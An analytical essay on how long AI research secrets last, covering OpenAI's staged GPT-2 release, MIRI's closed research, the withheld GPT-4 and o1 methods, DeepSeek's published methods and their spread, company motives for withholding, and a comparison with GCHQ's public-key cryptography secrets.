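Many prominent researchers criticised OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding it was either futile or a way to create hype. OpenAI released the two middle sizes in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. We can't tell from this whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little danger to begin with.

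Others trained their own versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size and would release it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to, partly because he didn't want to undermine a norm of caution that might matter more for later systems. His model was also weaker than the original. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, released their own version. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

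The full GPT-2 was unavailable to the public for about six months. But OpenAI had published a paper explaining how the model worked, so replicating it mostly required money and a similar collection of text. The case tested withholding a trained model, and it provides little evidence about how long a laboratory could protect an unpublished method.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most results of its new research private unless it explicitly decided to publish them. It worried that a clearer understanding of how to build AI could help others create AGI sooner. It also wanted to let its staff explore ideas without first working out whether each one was safe to share.

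In December 2020, MIRI reported that the main line of research had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to focus on it. Because the details stayed private, outsiders can't tell whether the work contained anything dangerous or whether criticism from other researchers would have exposed its problems sooner. The work may have stayed secret because it contained little worth discovering.

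### GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training compute, data and training methods. OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

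Four months later, SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's design and training costs, including its use of mixture of experts. OpenAI did not confirm the details. Even if they were accurate, a small group couldn't have done much with them, because the described training run needed thousands of chips.

The next secret was more relevant to small groups. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The company said the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and published charts showing that scores rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning before answering. It kept the training method secret. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of several reasons.

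Just over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek published R1 and explained how it had trained the model. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so the rediscovery may not have been fully independent. But DeepSeek had described R1's way of comparing groups of answers in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

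The rediscovery came four months after the announcement. OpenAI must have had its method for some time before it released a finished model, so the gap between discovery and rediscovery was longer.

### What other developers did with DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek published its methods in detail, along with the weights of its main models. In February 2025 it also released much of the software that made its training and inference efficient, including fast programs for 8-bit arithmetic and for communication between chips.

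Small groups could use some of the published R1 work almost immediately. Within days of its release, a team at Berkeley led by Jiayi Pan used similar reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to solve a number puzzle. The model learned to check its answers and try again, and the team reported a cost of under $30. The task was narrow and the team started from an existing model, but R1 had already shown that such training was worth trying.

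Large developers also used DeepSeek's publications. ByteDance and Alibaba published modified versions of its reinforcement learning method in 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3, including its compressed storage of keys and values. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Meta hoped to implement some of DeepSeek's advances in its systems. The methods therefore spread to companies with far more chips than DeepSeek and to groups with far fewer, which is consistent with Pilz, Heim and Brown's distinction between access and performance effects.

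We can't tell how long these developers would have taken to find the methods themselves, because once the methods were published they no longer had to look. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly. He also thought publishing helped DeepSeek attract talented people.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

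Companies may decide not to publish because they fear misuse or because they fear competition. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that teams with only industry authors were about 32% less likely to release their code than purely academic teams. They sampled 565 papers from the NeurIPS conference, but only 94 presented a new model, so the exact figure is uncertain. The study also doesn't show why the companies withheld their code.

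Besiroglu and colleagues note that, besides helping with recruitment, publishing can serve as marketing and prevent a rival from patenting the same idea. Releasing a model can also encourage outsiders to improve it. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

The companies' own statements, and reports from their staff, give some idea of their motives:

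| Developer | What it said or reportedly did | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it | Safety |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Generally did not publish research on improving capabilities | To avoid speeding up AI progress |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Left the training details out of its GPT-4 report | Competition and safety |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Reportedly delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months | Competition |
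| Meta, July 2025 | Said it would be careful about which models it made open | Safety |

In a 2019 statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google said reviewers would consider how unusual the work was and whether anyone could reduce the risks. Current and former researchers later told the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had added layers of approval and was reluctant to publish anything that might help competitors. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

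Anthropic's stated policy is the closest example of withholding efficiency methods for safety reasons, since many of those methods also improve capabilities. But the policy also protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which reason matters more unless the two would lead to different actions.

A company concerned mainly about safety might show a dangerous method privately to a government institute, or keep it secret even after it had lost its commercial value, while one concerned mainly about competition might publish it as soon as rivals had something better. A fixed six-month delay fits a competitive motive better, unless somebody uses the time to prepare defences. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 fits a safety motive better, since the company watched for misuse between stages and eventually gave the model away.

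Developers can release a model without publishing how to make it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it provided the weights but not the training data or a full training recipe. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released weights with more detailed technical reports that year, but generally kept their training data private. A small group that wanted to train such a model from scratch would have to find its own data and work out the undisclosed training details.

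### How long the secrets lasted

The table compares the cases in which someone else later found or reproduced what the first group had withheld.

| Secret | First group had it | Another group had it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much carbon absorbs neutrons | April 1940 | January 1941, with a different answer | 9 months |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1969 or 1970 | 1976 | 6 to 7 years |
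| Cocks's method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Williamson's method | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| The full GPT-2 model | February 2019 | August 2019 | 6 months |
| How to train a model like o1 | By September 2024 | January 2025 | At least 4 months |

The AI secrets lasted for months and the cryptographic ones for years. One likely reason is that GCHQ gave no hint that it had found anything. OpenAI announced both of its models, so everyone knew what was possible and roughly how it had been done. Many more people were also working on language models in 2024 than on public cryptography in the early 1970s.

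GCHQ's experience shows how much a hint can help. Singh reports that Cocks and Williamson each took less than an hour to find a working method after they learned of Ellis's idea. Outsiders who hadn't heard of it needed years. News that a laboratory had trained a human-level system on 16 chips could be a similar hint.

But these delays are probably not typical of secrets. We mostly learn about a secret when somebody rediscovers it, leaks it or decides to reveal it. If GCHQ had destroyed its papers, historians would credit Diffie and Hellman alone. According to Schneier, the NSA has sometimes claimed that it invented public-key cryptography before hearing of the British work, but nobody outside the agency knows whether this is true.

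An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose laboratories keep 100 methods secret, and outsiders take an average of one year to rediscover each of the 50 easy ones and 20 years to rediscover each of the 50 hard ones. In both groups, the chance of rediscovery stays the same from year to year. After five years, outsiders would have found about 50 of the easy methods and 11 of the hard ones. A historian who could study only those 61 cases would calculate an average delay of about 1.2 years, although the average for all 100 is 10.5 years.

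Rediscovery within a few months is therefore evidence mainly about ideas that many people were already close to finding. R1's training method combined known techniques, and several companies were working on the same problem. A brain-like learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would be different, since researchers have studied the cortex for decades without finding one. If a group found one and told nobody, it could stay secret much longer than any result in the table.
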